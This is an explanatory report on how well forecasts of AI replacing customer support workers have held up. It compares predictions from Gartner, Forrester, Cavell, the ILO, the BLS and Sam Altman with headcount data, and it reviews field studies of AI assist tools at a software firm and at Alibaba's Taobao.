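# What customer support deployments show about forecasting AI labour substitution

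## What do support workers do, and what would count as replacing them?

Customer support workers help people who are already customers of a company or public body. They work by phone, chat or email, answering questions, taking complaints, changing orders and accounts, and fixing problems. Most work in a contact centre or log in to one from home. The research firm Gartner (2022) put their number at about 17 million worldwide. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Customer Service Representatives*, counted nearly three million in the United States in 2022, across almost every industry. The job typically requires a high-school diploma and short training, and median pay was $19.08 an hour in May 2023.

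Customer support was among the first kinds of office work in which firms used generative AI (software that composes its own replies) on a large scale, and among the jobs that forecasters most confidently expected to disappear. That makes it a rare case in which one can compare predictions of labour substitution with several years of results. Substitution means AI doing work that an employer would otherwise have paid people to do, whether or not anybody loses a job. Applying this definition takes some care because customers never see a good part of support work.

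### One late refund

A customer returns a pair of boots to an online shop, and three weeks later she has not received her refund. She starts with self-service, the pages where customers look things up for themselves. The tracking page lists the return as received and a help article promises refunds within fourteen days, but neither explains why hers is late. Her experience is common. When Gartner (2024) surveyed 5,728 customers in December 2023, 73% used self-service at some point, but only 14% of issues were fully resolved there. Even among issues that customers described as "very simple", the share was 36%. Better software may well have raised those figures since.

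Next she opens the chat window. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that responds first to customers on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. The chatbot retrieves the customer's order history and suggests a remedy from a predefined set of actions. Such a set doesn't help with the boots, because the chatbot can only tell her again about the fourteen days or start a new return. She asks for a person, and the chatbot transfers her, which is called an escalation.

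Automated web chats are often passed to a worker. According to ContactBabel's *The 2025 US Contact Center Decision-Makers' Guide*, automation handled 10% of web chats from start to finish in 2024 and began another 29% before a worker took over. Workers handled the other 61% alone. A worker therefore took over about three-quarters of the chats that automation began. These percentages are rough, because the guide is based on answers from 192 American organisations, according to Contact Center Pipeline's *The Great Contact Center Standoff*.

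A first-line worker picks up the chat. She is a generalist who takes whatever comes next in the queue, and she often has several chats open at once. On Taobao she has a side panel with the customer's details, orders and earlier conversations, and a searchable library that holds suggested replies and the standard procedure for each kind of problem. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes these procedures as decision trees, with set replies and recommended actions for common situations. In the boots case, she works out from the order history that the warehouse booked the return under somebody else's order number.

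The customer can get her money only after somebody corrects the record in the warehouse system, which allows the payment system to release it. First-line workers in this shop don't have permission to do either, so the case goes to a specialist on the payments team, who makes both changes and leaves a note on the file. The conversation took a few minutes, but the two database edits solved the problem. An AI that talks well but cannot make those edits leaves the customer without her money.

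Some contacts could also be prevented. Managers use the term failure demand for contacts that arise because something went wrong earlier, and it can make up most of the work. According to the National Audit Office's *Customer service* (2024), the UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), estimated that 72% of its calls in 2023–24 were failure demand. This includes calls caused by HMRC's own delays and process failures or by customers' mistakes, and calls to chase progress. A better barcode scanner in the boot warehouse would reduce the shop's contacts without any AI in the support team, but someone who saw only the reduction might credit the chatbot.

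### What support centres count

Handling time is the time a support worker spends working on one contact, meaning one customer conversation on any channel. In ContactBabel's survey, the average American service call lasted 423 seconds in 2024, just over seven minutes. Workers in the same survey spent 49.6% of their time talking and 13.7% on wrap-up, the notes and forms that follow a call. At that ratio, a seven-minute call takes about nine minutes of work. Chats are harder to time because workers may answer other customers between messages. The average Taobao chat that Wang and colleagues recorded lasted 462 seconds from beginning to end, but the worker may not have spent all of that time on it.

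Containment is the share of contacts that end without reaching a person. ContactBabel's 10% of web chats is a containment figure, so it would include any customers who gave up, and it doesn't show how many got what they came for. In the first eleven months of 2023–24, HMRC deflected nearly a third of its calls, meaning it played a message about its online services and in some cases then ended the call. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC did not know how many of those callers went on to settle the matter online.

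Customers want their problems solved, but published resolution rates vary widely. SQM Group, which surveys customers after their calls, puts the average centre at 70% resolved on the first call, or 1.4 calls per problem. The software firm MaxContact surveyed 300 UK managers for its 2025–26 *UK Contact Centre KPI Benchmarking Insights Report* and found a rate of 40.9%. HMRC (2026) reported that 84.0% of customers were "once and done" in July 2026, a figure that covers online services as well as phone and webchat. These rates measure different things. SQM relies on customers' judgement, MaxContact relies on managers' reports, and HMRC includes online transactions that may never have needed a conversation. A resolution rate is close to useless for comparing one firm with another, or an AI with a person, unless its definition is given.

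Many centres therefore fall back on counting repeat contacts, in which the same customer returns about the same problem within a set number of days. Even this count depends on the number of days chosen. Wang and colleagues use seven, and 43% of the Taobao chats in their data led to a repeat contact in that time. Ni and colleagues, on the same site, use three. Repeat contacts matter for judging automation because a customer whose chat was "contained" by software on Monday can come back to a support worker on Thursday, and a firm that looks only at containment will count Monday's chat as a success.

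Attrition, which means workers leaving voluntarily, is high in customer support. The American centres in ContactBabel's data lost an average of 30% of their staff in 2024. A centre with that much turnover has to hire constantly to keep the same number of staff, so it can shrink quickly by hiring less.

Outsourcing means paying another company to supply the workers, often from a country with lower wages, such as the Philippines or India. The largest outsourcer, Teleperformance, has nearly 490,000 employees and operates in nearly 100 countries. Customer care brought in 63% of its core services revenue in 2025, according to its *Integrated Report 2025*. When a bank cuts back its contract with an outsourcer, the jobs disappear from the outsourcer's payroll and the bank announces no layoffs.

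### Menus, scripts, assist tools and AI agents

Automation in support is much older than generative AI. The phone menu ("press 1 for billing") lets callers choose among fixed branches that end in a recording, a simple transaction or a queue. About 77% of the centres in ContactBabel's survey still had one. Scripted chatbots similarly sort a customer's typed message into a category and return an answer or action prepared for that category. Both work well for problems their designers anticipated and badly for everything else, including ordinary problems that a customer describes in an unexpected way.

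An assist tool helps the support worker, who still deals with the customer. The one that Alibaba built in 2023 reads the chat, diagnoses the problem and proposes a solution as a text message, which the worker can send, change or ignore. In the case of the boots, an assist tool might have spotted the mismatched order number sooner, but the worker would still have had to pass the case on.

An AI agent replies to customers directly and also carries out steps such as issuing a refund. The system that Wang and colleagues studied on Taobao in August 2024 used a large language model to interpret what the customer wrote and decide what to do next. Alibaba limited it to standardised problems, which made up less than 10% of all chats, and assigned a support worker to supervise each of its chats. Monitoring software flagged conversations that seemed likely to fail and passed them to that worker, who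 could also step in unprompted.

These distinctions get lost in ordinary usage. ContactBabel, for instance, puts chatbots and "virtual agents" into one category, so we can't tell how much of its 10% was scripts and how much was language models. The difference matters for forecasting because a script improves only when somebody writes more of it, while a system built on a language model can improve when the model does.

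### Four things that "replaced" can mean

A claim that AI is replacing support workers can refer to tasks, contacts, hours or jobs. Forecasts and news reports switch between these, sometimes within a few lines. Gartner's 2022 forecast gave both the share of interactions that would be automated, "one in 10", and a reduction in labour costs of $80 billion. The same page also described automating part of an interaction. Gartner thought software that collects the customer's name, policy number and reason for calling could save up to a third of the time a worker would normally spend on the interaction.

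Suppose the boot shop has ten support workers. Together they handle 2,000 contacts a week at six minutes each, which takes 200 hours. They spend the rest of their time on training, paperwork and waiting for the next customer.

The shop first buys a tool that writes the note at the end of each conversation. AI now does a task that workers used to do 2,000 times a week, but it handles none of the contacts, because all 2,000 customers still reach a person.

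Now suppose the shop buys an AI agent instead, and it takes over the 500 easiest contacts, the ones asking where a parcel is. These took three minutes each, so the agent removes a quarter of the contacts but only 25 of the 200 hours of work. The other 1,500 contacts still need a person. If workers spend one extra minute on each of them, perhaps because managers have stopped hurrying them, that adds 25 hours, and the shop needs as many hours of human work as before.

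If there is no extra minute, the 25 hours are free. The shop can cut overtime or shorten each worker's week by two and a half hours. People then do less paid support work, but the shop still employs all ten workers.

Employment falls only when the shop dismisses someone or leaves a vacancy open. At 30% annual attrition, about three of its ten support workers will leave within the year anyway, so the shop can go down to nine by replacing only two. A count of layoffs will miss this cut, though there is one job fewer for applicants. Conversely, a count of the shop's own staff can overstate replacement by AI. If the shop hands its whole queue to an outsourcer in Manila, its support staff falls from ten to none, but AI has replaced nobody.

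The steps can also come in a different order. If the note-writing tool saves a minute per contact, it frees about 33 hours a week, more than the AI agent did, without handling any customer conversations.

HMRC used digital services and call deflection, rather than an AI agent, to reduce calls to its phone lines, and the number of calls answered fell much more than the amount of work or staff. The National Audit Office found that HMRC's advisers answered 22% fewer calls in 2022–23 than in 2019–20, but each call took 21% longer to handle, averaging 13 minutes 48 seconds, up from 11 minutes 24 seconds. Together, these changes left about 94% of the work (0.78 × 1.21), which matches the 6% fall in hours that the auditors reported. Staff numbers in the personal tax directorate, the largest in customer service, fell by only 4% over a period one year longer.

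The auditors were not certain why calls had lengthened. Simple queries may have moved online, advisers may have become less efficient, or customers who finally got through may have raised all their questions in one call. The fall in calls was not entirely due to self-service, because HMRC was also deliberately restricting its phone service and many callers never reached an adviser. Still, a staffing forecast based on the number of calls answered would have been wrong by a factor of about five.

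The employment record for support work is mixed, even though much of it looks like something software can take over and forecasters have been predicting its end for years.

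## What was predicted for call-centre jobs, and how have the predictions fared?

Forecasters were publishing estimates of how much support work would be automated years before ChatGPT. To check an estimate, we need to know what it counts, what date it applies to and whether anyone publishes a comparable figure. People repeat many of the best-known predictions as forecasts of job losses, although they count tasks, contacts or firms.

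### Two estimates from before generative AI

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, gave customer service representatives a 0.55 probability of computerisation, the same as commercial pilots, and gave telemarketers 0.99. By computerisation they meant that computer-controlled equipment could take over the whole job. They labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then trained a statistical classifier on those labels to estimate a probability for each of 702 occupations. The classifier used nine features from a US government database of occupations, such as how much persuasion, originality or finger dexterity a job demands. Customer service representatives were not among the 70, so their score came entirely from the classifier.

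To check the classifier, the two Oxford researchers trained it on half of their labels and had it predict the other half. It did this well, which shows that their judgements followed a consistent pattern but not that they were right. The researchers were also more careful than their reputation suggests, writing, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." Their timescale of "perhaps a decade or two" applied to occupations scoring above 0.7, and they expected the middle band, which includes support work, to be automated more slowly. The 0.55 score comes with no date or number of jobs, so nothing that happens to call centres could prove it wrong.

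The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, was more alarming in 2016, when its *ASEAN in Transformation* estimated that 89% of wage workers in Philippine call centres and related outsourcing were at high risk of automation. The estimate came from simulations of which jobs were susceptible to digital technology. The ILO was looking a couple of decades ahead and did not think mass displacement was imminent, according to UN News' *As robotics advance in South-East Asia, investment needed to build skilled workforce* (2016).

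Those qualifications were soon dropped. *Automation seen biggest risk for BPO workers* (Cahiles-Magkilat, 2017), an article in the Manila Bulletin, reported the 89% figure with no time horizon. The figure came through JLL, a property consultancy presenting its "Future of Work" concept.

The Philippine industry had 1.3 million workers at the time. By the end of 2025 it had about 1.9 million, a rise of 46%, according to Human Resources Director's *AI was meant to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026). That total also covers back-office and technology work. The ILO's estimate covered a couple of decades, which run into the 2030s, so it hasn't failed yet. But anyone who took it in 2017 as a warning that nine-tenths of these jobs would soon go has so far been wrong, because the industry has grown.

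In 2016 the ILO put 49% of all Philippine workers at high risk. Its specialists now put only 3% to 4% of jobs in countries such as the Philippines at greater risk of full replacement by generative AI, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *Philippines among ASEAN countries most affected by AI at work, report finds*. The two estimates cover different technologies, but much of the gap probably comes from whether a job counts as "at risk" when software can do part of it or only when software can do nearly all of it.

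### Gartner's forecast for 2026

In August 2022, Gartner forecast that by the end of 2026 automation would handle one in ten interactions, up from 1.6%, and save $80 billion in labour costs. The two predictions have fared very differently.

The first half has probably come true. There is no industry-wide count, but ContactBabel's figure for American web chats was already 10% in 2024, and companies have deployed AI more widely since. Nicastro's *AI Will Eliminate Nearly Half of All Customer Service Jobs by 2030* gives examples that the research firm Forrester collected. AI resolves 90% of travellers' inquiries at Heathrow Airport and handles 68% of customers' inquiries at Rocket Money, a personal finance app. These are showcase customers, and ContactBabel's figure covers only chat, so the evidence supports only the rough conclusion that the prediction was about right or somewhat low.

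The forecast of $80 billion in savings looks badly wrong, and some arithmetic would have raised doubts in 2022. If automating a tenth of interactions saves a tenth of labour costs, the world must spend about $800 billion a year on support labour. That is $47,000 for each of Gartner's 17 million workers. Full-time work at the American median wage pays about $40,000 a year, and many of the 17 million work in countries with far lower pay. Contacts that AI handles only in part could add to the savings, but they would have to add a great deal to make up the difference.

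Some firms have saved large sums, but these are small compared with the $80 billion total. Microsoft has cut its support workforce from about 50,000 to 40,000, including contractors, and one of its executives put the savings at about $750 million a year, according to Slashdot's *'AI's Decimation of Call Center Jobs Has Begun'*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. More than a hundred companies would have to save as much as Microsoft to reach $80 billion. Worldwide call-centre headcount is only 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, which is about 900,000 jobs by Gartner's count of workers. Even if AI had caused the whole fall, each job would have had to cost almost $90,000 a year for the savings to reach $80 billion. Firms also save by not hiring, which doesn't show up as a fall in headcount, so the exact total can't be calculated, but it would take an implausible amount of avoided hiring to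 make up the difference.

The forecast also left out the cost of the AI. In January 2026, according to Human Resources Director, Gartner predicted that generative AI would cost more than $3 per resolved problem by 2030, more than many offshore workers cost today. A firm could therefore save its share of the $80 billion in labour costs and be no better off.

### The Philippine roadmap

A month after Gartner's forecast, the Philippine outsourcing industry published one that predicted growth instead. The IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines, the industry's main lobby, released a "Roadmap 2028" with 1.1 million additional jobs over six years, for a total of 2.5 million, and $59 billion in annual revenue, as reported in Philstar's *IT-BPM revenue to double by 2028* (2022). These were targets the association had set for its own members, and its previous revenue target had been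 too high. That roadmap aimed for $40 billion by the end of 2022, but revenue was $29.49 billion in 2021 and reached roughly $40 billion only in 2025.

In February 2024 the association decided to refresh the roadmap because of AI and promised an "ambitious" version, according to Philstar's *BPO industry rides AI wave* (2024). In July 2026 it cut its 2028 targets to between 1.85 million and 2.14 million jobs and between $43.3 billion and $50.5 billion in revenue, according to BusinessWorld's *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (2026). It blamed the rapid adoption of AI and stronger foreign competition. Its president, Jack Madrid, said the industry had to "be honest about what we can achieve realistically".

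Until 2025 the industry was close to its original course. Adding 1.1 million jobs to reach 2.5 million implies a starting point of about 1.4 million, and steady growth from there would have brought the total to roughly 1.95 million by the end of 2025. The industry had about 1.9 million. Growth is forecast to slow in 2026. Manila Bulletin's *IT-BPM sector raises 2026 revenue target to $42 billion* (2025) gave a forecast of 1.97 million workers for that year, since trimmed to 1.96 million. That would be growth of about 60,000 in a year, a third of the pace the roadmap needed. At the bottom of the new range, the industry would have slightly fewer workers in 2028 than in 2025.

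The association cut its revenue target by 14% to 27% and its jobs target by 14% to 26%, so projected revenue per worker in 2028 is almost unchanged from the old roadmap, at about $23,500. If AI were letting the same workers serve many more customers, one would expect the jobs target to fall further than the revenue target. The new targets look more like those of an industry that expects to win less business, although falling prices per contact would have the same effect. Either way, the revision is weak evidence that AI is replacing Philippine workers one for one, even though AI was named as a cause.

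### Forecasts after ChatGPT

The less dramatic forecasts have done fairly well. In May 2024, Gartner (2024) forecast that tools that assist support workers would reduce demand for those workers by about 2% a year from 2024 through 2026, or nearly 6% in all. Worldwide headcount has fallen by about that much since the end of 2023. The match is partly luck, because Gartner also expected the number of contacts to grow by 16% between 2024 and 2028, which would have offset part of the reduction.

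Cavell, a research firm that advises providers of communications and contact-centre software, also started with a cautious forecast. Its 2024 report, covered in TelcoNews' *AI won't displace contact centre agents significantly until 2026*, drew on interviews with providers, who found that their customers still wanted a person to confirm the AI's suggestions. The timing was fairly good for a forecast of this kind, since Bloomberg was reporting the start of large cuts in August 2026.

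Cavell's next forecast has fared worse. *Bombshell Study Finds That Global Contact Center Agent Roles Will Increase* (Fisher, 2025) reported that Cavell expected the number of support workers to grow from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million by 2029, with automation holding back growth by 1.9 million roles, implying 18.7 million without automation. Cavell's own announcement, *Global Displacement of 1.9m Contact Centre Agents by Automation by 2029*, described the 1.9 million as workers who will have been "replaced". Both wordings describe substitution, but only the 16.8 million can be compared with actual headcount, which has been falling.

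The historical record supported Cavell's forecast. According to Smart Customer Service's *Whither the Agent Amid AI's Rising Popularity?*, the number of support workers in the world had held steady at between 15 and 17 million for a decade or more, through the arrival of phone menus, chatbots and better call routing. Gartner's figure of 17 million for 2022 and Cavell's of 15.3 million for 2025 are not good evidence of a fall of a tenth, because the two firms made separate estimates and the difference between them is no larger than the width of that range.

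The US Bureau of Labor Statistics erred in the opposite direction. It projected that employment of customer service representatives would fall by 5% between 2024 and 2034, to 2,673,300. The research group CMP Research counted 2,595,750 in 2025, already below the projection for 2034, according to Lewis's *The Contact Center Workforce Just Hit Its 2034 Forecast, Nine Years Early*, a post on the blog of a company that sells voice AI. The Bureau's projections and its annual wage survey do not cover quite the same workers, so part of the apparent drop of 218,000 in one year may come from comparing the two, but the projected decline was almost certainly too slow.

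Other widely quoted numbers from this period are little help in predicting employment. *Generative AI, the American worker, and the future of work* (Kinder, Briggs and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Brookings Institution, estimated exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. It found that more than 30% of all workers could see at least half of their tasks disrupted. For customer service, the figure usually quoted from Brookings is 86% of tasks. That figure has no deadline and is not a forecast of employment. Like Frey and Osborne's 0.55, it describes what the technology might be able to do.

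Allwork.Space (2025) reported that AI was set to replace large sections of the customer service workforce within a few years. In support, it cited Gartner's forecast that AI would resolve up to 80% of common customer service issues unaided by 2029, but that forecast does not estimate how many workers AI would replace.

Forrester predicted that generative AI would displace 100,000 front-line workers at the largest outsourcers in 2025, according to Smart Customer Service's *Generative AI Will Displace 100,000 Agents in 2025, Forrester Predicts*. The year has passed, but there is still no good way to check the prediction, because an outsourcer's headcount also changes when it wins or loses a client.

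### Altman's two remarks

In July 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said at the US Federal Reserve that some categories of job were "just like totally, totally gone", and singled out customer support. Ten months later, he told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference that he was "delighted to be wrong". *Human Resources Director* presented the second remark as a reversal of the first.

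Altman's fuller quotation, according to TechRadar's *'I'm delighted to be wrong about this'*, was "I thought there would have been more impact on entry-level white-collar jobs." This is about office work in general and how much had happened by May 2026. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) gave a broader version, in which Altman had been wrong to expect AI to wipe out entire categories of jobs, but even in that account he did not mention customer support. It seems safer to read Altman as conceding only that the losses were coming more slowly than expected.

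Altman's original remark gave no date, so the passage of time alone can't prove it wrong. If he meant that support jobs would vanish within a year or so, he was wrong, since millions of people still do them. If he meant only that AI would eventually be able to do the work, the number of support workers in 2026 doesn't test the claim. His company sells the models that would replace these workers, and it had reason to impress buyers in 2025 and perhaps to calm the public in 2026.

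### Forrester's 49%

The most quoted figure of 2026 comes from Forrester's *AI Will Reshape Customer Service Jobs In Dramatic Ways*, which predicts that AI will cause 49% of current customer service jobs to disappear by 2030. CX Dive has since reported that AI would halve the number of jobs, while Bloomberg reported Forrester analyst Kate Leggett's estimate that almost half of roles would be "affected". These are three different predictions, because a job can be affected without disappearing, and a current job can disappear while a new one takes its place.

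Nicastro describes Forrester's illustrative model of one large contact centre, where total staff fall from 1,191 to 880 after two years and 504 after five, a drop of 58%. By the fifth year the AI has reached 80% containment and front-line workers have also fallen by 80%, from 1,000 to 200. In the model, then, each percentage point of containment removes one percentage point of front-line jobs. That ratio holds only if the number of contacts stays the same and the contacts left for people take no longer than the ones that went to the AI. Forrester advises managers to hold volumes steady when they simulate their future staffing. The boot shop's AI agent, however, took a quarter of the contacts but only an eighth of the work.

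Forrester's other forecasts point to smaller losses. *AI to Cut 350,000 US Contact Centre Jobs by 2031, Forrester Finds* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy Renascence, reports a Forrester projection of 350,000 fewer support workers in the United States by 2031. That is about 12% of the nearly three million people in the occupation in 2022, whereas 49% would be around 1.4 million. The larger figure may count lost jobs without subtracting new ones, but that can't fully explain the difference, because the staffing model includes new roles such as AI agent builders and still has 58% fewer staff. The model describes a large consumer-facing centre, where Forrester expects the deepest cuts.

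In November 2025, Forrester's *Predictions 2026* forecast only that one in four brands would see a 10% rise in successful simple self-service by the end of 2026, and that each support worker would have an hour less work a day. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* warns that estimates of job shrinkage are "all over the place" and that many centres won't reach the projected rates of automation. The warning is sensible, but it applies to the 49% figure too.

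### Predictions of a reversal

In mid-2025 research firms also began to predict that companies would change their minds about job cuts. Gartner (2025) said in June that half of the organisations that expected to cut their support workforce significantly would abandon those plans by 2027. Gartner (2026) said in February that half of the companies that had attributed job cuts to AI would rehire people by 2027 to do similar work under different job titles.

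Both predictions could come true in full while support employment kept falling. The June prediction is about plans to cut jobs, and the February one is about workers who have already lost theirs. A company that plans to cut 200 support workers and then drops the idea counts towards the June prediction, although its headcount never changes. A company that dismisses 200 workers and later hires 20 "customer advisers" counts towards the February prediction, although it still has 180 fewer people than before.

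In Gartner's October 2025 survey of 321 customer service leaders, only 20% had reduced staff because of AI, so if half of those companies rehire somebody, that is about one in ten of the companies surveyed. The evidence behind the June prediction was weaker. Gartner had polled 163 leaders and found that 95% planned to keep human workers, but that 95% would include a company that keeps five workers out of five hundred.

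Gartner does not expect the jobs to come back. In September 2025 it predicted that no Fortune 500 company (one of the 500 largest in the United States by revenue) would have fully eliminated human customer service by 2028, and added, "We expect fewer human agents" (Gartner, 2025). The prediction about full elimination would hold even if each company kept only one human agent.

It is too early to judge the June and February predictions, and "by 2027" could mean the start of that year or the end. They may remain hard to judge even with more time. A fair test would need a list of the companies that were planning cuts in June 2025, and companies rarely announce that they have dropped a plan. Rehiring is also hard to trace when job titles change. A later Gartner survey, cited by Rennyson in *Before you cut your contact center workforce for AI agents*, found that 31% of leaders had cut roles or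 planned to by early 2027, with AI as a factor. That doesn't suggest companies have abandoned their plans in large numbers, but the survey question combined plans with completed cuts, so we can't tell how many plans have been dropped.

Forrester's *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate* predicted in January 2026 that employers would quietly reverse over half of the layoffs they had attributed to AI. The prediction covers all occupations and counts layoffs rather than companies, so it could fail even if most companies rehired someone, as long as each took back only a few workers.

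Research firms can profit from forecasts in either direction. Forrester offered a $300 webinar on its 49% forecast. Gartner's service practice advises the heads of support departments, who have reason to welcome forecasts that their departments will survive. Cavell's clients include software vendors, many of whom charge for each worker who uses the product and so gain from a growing workforce. But commercial interest does not fully explain the misses, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics had nothing to sell and still underestimated how fast American call-centre jobs would disappear.

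### The predictions side by side

The table shows where each prediction stood in early December 2026. "Open" means the deadline has not passed and the evidence doesn't yet favour either side.

| Prediction | Unit predicted | Deadline | Outcome so far | Direction of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013: 0.55 | Probability that software could do the whole occupation | None for support work | Occupation still exists | Cannot be scored |
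| ILO, 2016: 89% | Philippine outsourcing workers at high risk | A couple of decades | Industry grew from 1.3 to 1.9 million | Open; far too pessimistic if read as imminent job loss |
| Gartner, August 2022: one in ten | Interactions automated | 2026 | Probably reached | About right, or too low |
| Gartner, August 2022: $80 billion | Labour cost saved | 2026 | Nowhere near, on the available evidence | Savings too high |
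| Philippine roadmap, 2022 (Philstar): 2.5 million | Jobs in the industry | 2028 | 1.9 million in 2025; target cut to 1.85–2.14 million | Too many jobs |
| Gartner, May 2024: down 2% a year | Demand for support workers | 2026 | Global headcount 5.3% below its peak | About right, partly by luck |
| Kinder and colleagues, 2024: 86% | Tasks exposed to AI | None | Not a forecast of jobs | Cannot be scored |
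| Forrester, for 2025 (Smart Customer Service): 100,000 | Workers displaced at the largest outsourcers | 2025 | No matching count | Unknown |
| Gartner, 2025 (Allwork.Space): up to 80% | Common issues resolved without a person | 2029 | Open | None yet |
| Cavell, June 2025 (Fisher): 16.8 million | Support workers worldwide | 2029 | Headcount falling | Heading for too many jobs |
| Altman, July 2025 (Human Resources Director): "totally, totally gone" | A whole category of job | None | Millions still employed | Too fast, if it meant soon |
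| Bureau of Labor Statistics (Lewis): down 5% | US customer service representatives | 2034 | Already below that level in 2025 | Decline too slow |
| Forrester, 2026: 49% | Current customer service jobs | 2030 | Open | None yet |
| Gartner, June 2025: half | Organisations dropping planned cuts | 2027 | Open | None yet |
| Gartner, February 2026: half | Companies rehiring after cuts | 2027 | Open | None yet |
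| Forrester, January 2026: over half | Layoffs attributed to AI, all occupations | None stated | No matching count | Unknown |

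## What happens when AI advises support workers?

Firms gave support workers AI advice well before most of them let software handle customers alone, so the field evidence on assist tools is some of the longest-running. Three research teams have studied these tools in working support centres, and all three found that workers got faster, though by very different amounts. None of the teams could observe how many workers the employers later needed.

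### A software firm and an early language model

The best-known results come from *Generative AI at Work* by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025. They studied a Fortune 500 company that sells business software to small American firms and answers technical questions by chat. Nearly nine in ten of its support workers were outside the United States, mostly in the Philippines, and some worked for outsourcers. The questions were often hard, such as how to set up deductions from an employee's wages for child support, and the average chat lasted about 40 minutes.

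The assist tool ran on GPT-3, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. That language model came out two years before ChatGPT and is far weaker than anything a firm would buy today. The supplier trained it further on past customer chats, which were labelled with details such as whether the worker had solved the problem and how long it took, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. Another round of training favoured replies that showed empathy and pointed to the right documentation. During a chat, the tool offered the worker suggested replies and links to technical documents. It made no suggestion when it had too little training data, and even on a normal day 30–40% of chats got none.

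The data cover 5,172 workers and 3 million chats. Of those workers, 1,636 got the tool, most of them between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Each worker first had to attend a three-hour online session, which only two people could teach, and the firm's budget capped the number of users, so people on the same team started at different times. The share of the average team with the tool rose from about 5% in October 2020 to about 70% by January 2021.

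The staggered start let the researchers compare the change in each worker's output after getting the tool with the change over the same months among colleagues without it. They also adjusted for lasting differences between workers and for improvement with experience. The estimated gain in output was 15%. Without those two adjustments it was 24%, partly because the workers who got the tool were already better than the rest. Managers chose who went first, so this was not a randomised trial. The firm had run a small randomised pilot with similar results, but the researchers could identify only the 22 workers who received the tool and had to compare them with everybody else.

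Workers solved 1.97 problems an hour before they had the tool, and the tool raised that by 0.30. Chats became 3.7 minutes (8.5%) shorter, which alone would let a worker take about 9% more of them. Most of the remaining gain came from workers having more chats open at once. The share of problems solved rose 1.3 percentage points from 82%, a statistically insignificant change, and customer satisfaction barely changed.

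### Who gained, and what they learned

Gains varied widely around the 15% average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked workers by a mix of speed, problems solved and customer satisfaction. With the tool, the lowest fifth solved 36% more problems per hour. The top fifth solved no more than before, and their resolution rates and satisfaction scores fell slightly.

Gains varied similarly with experience. With the tool, workers in their first month solved about 0.7 more problems an hour, while those with more than a year in the job showed no gain. New workers began at around 1.8 problems an hour and took eight to ten months to reach 2.5 without the tool. Those who had it from the start reached 2.5 in two months.

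The likely explanation is that the tool passed on the habits of the best workers, whose chats had trained it, and so mostly gave those workers advice they already followed. After the rollout, weaker workers changed their wording more than strong ones did, and the two groups began to write more alike. The tool also cut chat times less on the most common problems, which even novices soon learn to solve, than on moderately rare ones (about 10% versus 14%).

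Part of the gain came from workers learning. The tool occasionally failed for minutes or hours, and the researchers looked at how workers did without it. Workers who had used it for only a month were hardly faster during an outage than before the rollout, but those who had used it for three months were faster. Only workers who had followed its suggestions closely showed this improvement. The estimates are noisy because outages were rare, and the researchers could measure only how long these chats took, not whether the customer's problem was solved.

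Workers followed 38% of the AI's suggestions on average. Output rose 10% among the fifth of workers who followed them least often in their first month, and close to 25% among the fifth who followed them most often. These groups may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't prove that following the suggestions more often caused the larger gain.

Customers also became politer. On a scale from −1 (hostile) to 1 (friendly), the average tone of their messages rose by 0.18, about half a standard deviation. Requests to speak to a manager fell by nearly a quarter, from about 6% of chats. Among workers with less than six months in the job, attrition was about 10 percentage points lower with the tool, down from 25%. The attrition result is the weakest of these because a person leaves a job only once, so the researchers could not compare the same worker before and after. Managers may also have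 given the tool to people they expected to stay.

### Alibaba's randomised trial

Ni and colleagues had a cleaner test because Alibaba assigned its assist tool at random. In early 2024, the company gave the tool to 2,895 of 5,940 support workers on Taobao, all with less than a year in the job. The others kept the usual side panel and library of replies. The data cover 2.56 million chats from the four weeks before the tool arrived and the four weeks after.

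Workers with the tool were free to ignore it, and on an average day they used a suggestion in 29% of their chats. About 18% never used one, while 6% used one in every chat. The researchers therefore estimated two effects.

The effect of access is the difference in outcomes between everyone who was offered the tool and everyone who wasn't, whether or not they used it. A firm can expect this effect if it switches the tool on and lets workers choose whether to use it. Access cut the time needed to identify the customer's issue by 7.9% and the length of the chat by 1.1%.

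The effect of use is harder to measure, because workers who chose to use the tool tended to have lower ratings and longer chats to begin with than those who didn't. A direct comparison would therefore make the tool look bad. Ni and colleagues instead took the effect of access, a 1.1% cut in chat length, and divided it by how much access had raised use, about 25 percentage points. Their full calculation gives an estimated 4.1% cut when a worker goes from never using the tool to using it in every chat. The method assumes that access made no difference to workers who ignored the tool, and the researchers found no significant change among those who never used it. The 4.1% applies to workers who chose to use the tool, so a firm that required everyone to use it might get a different result.

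The 7.9% reduction amounts to only about three seconds, because workers took about 36 seconds to identify the issue. Over the whole chat, which lasted nearly eight minutes, AI access saved about five seconds.

Customer ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale, but customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues point out that the tool did not change which remedies workers were allowed to offer, the same limit that held up the boots refund.

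Results got worse among the workers whom customers had rated highest before the trial. In that top fifth, access to the AI tool lowered ratings by 0.28 points and raised repeat contacts by 0.9 percentage points, and chats became no shorter. In the lowest fifth, ratings rose by 0.81 points and chats became 5.7% shorter. The top workers used the tool in only 18% of chats, against 39% for the bottom fifth, so they were not relying on it too much. The researchers think they multitasked more. When top-fifth workers used the tool, they spent longer in other customers' chats, replied more slowly later in the conversation, and had more customers come back within ten minutes.

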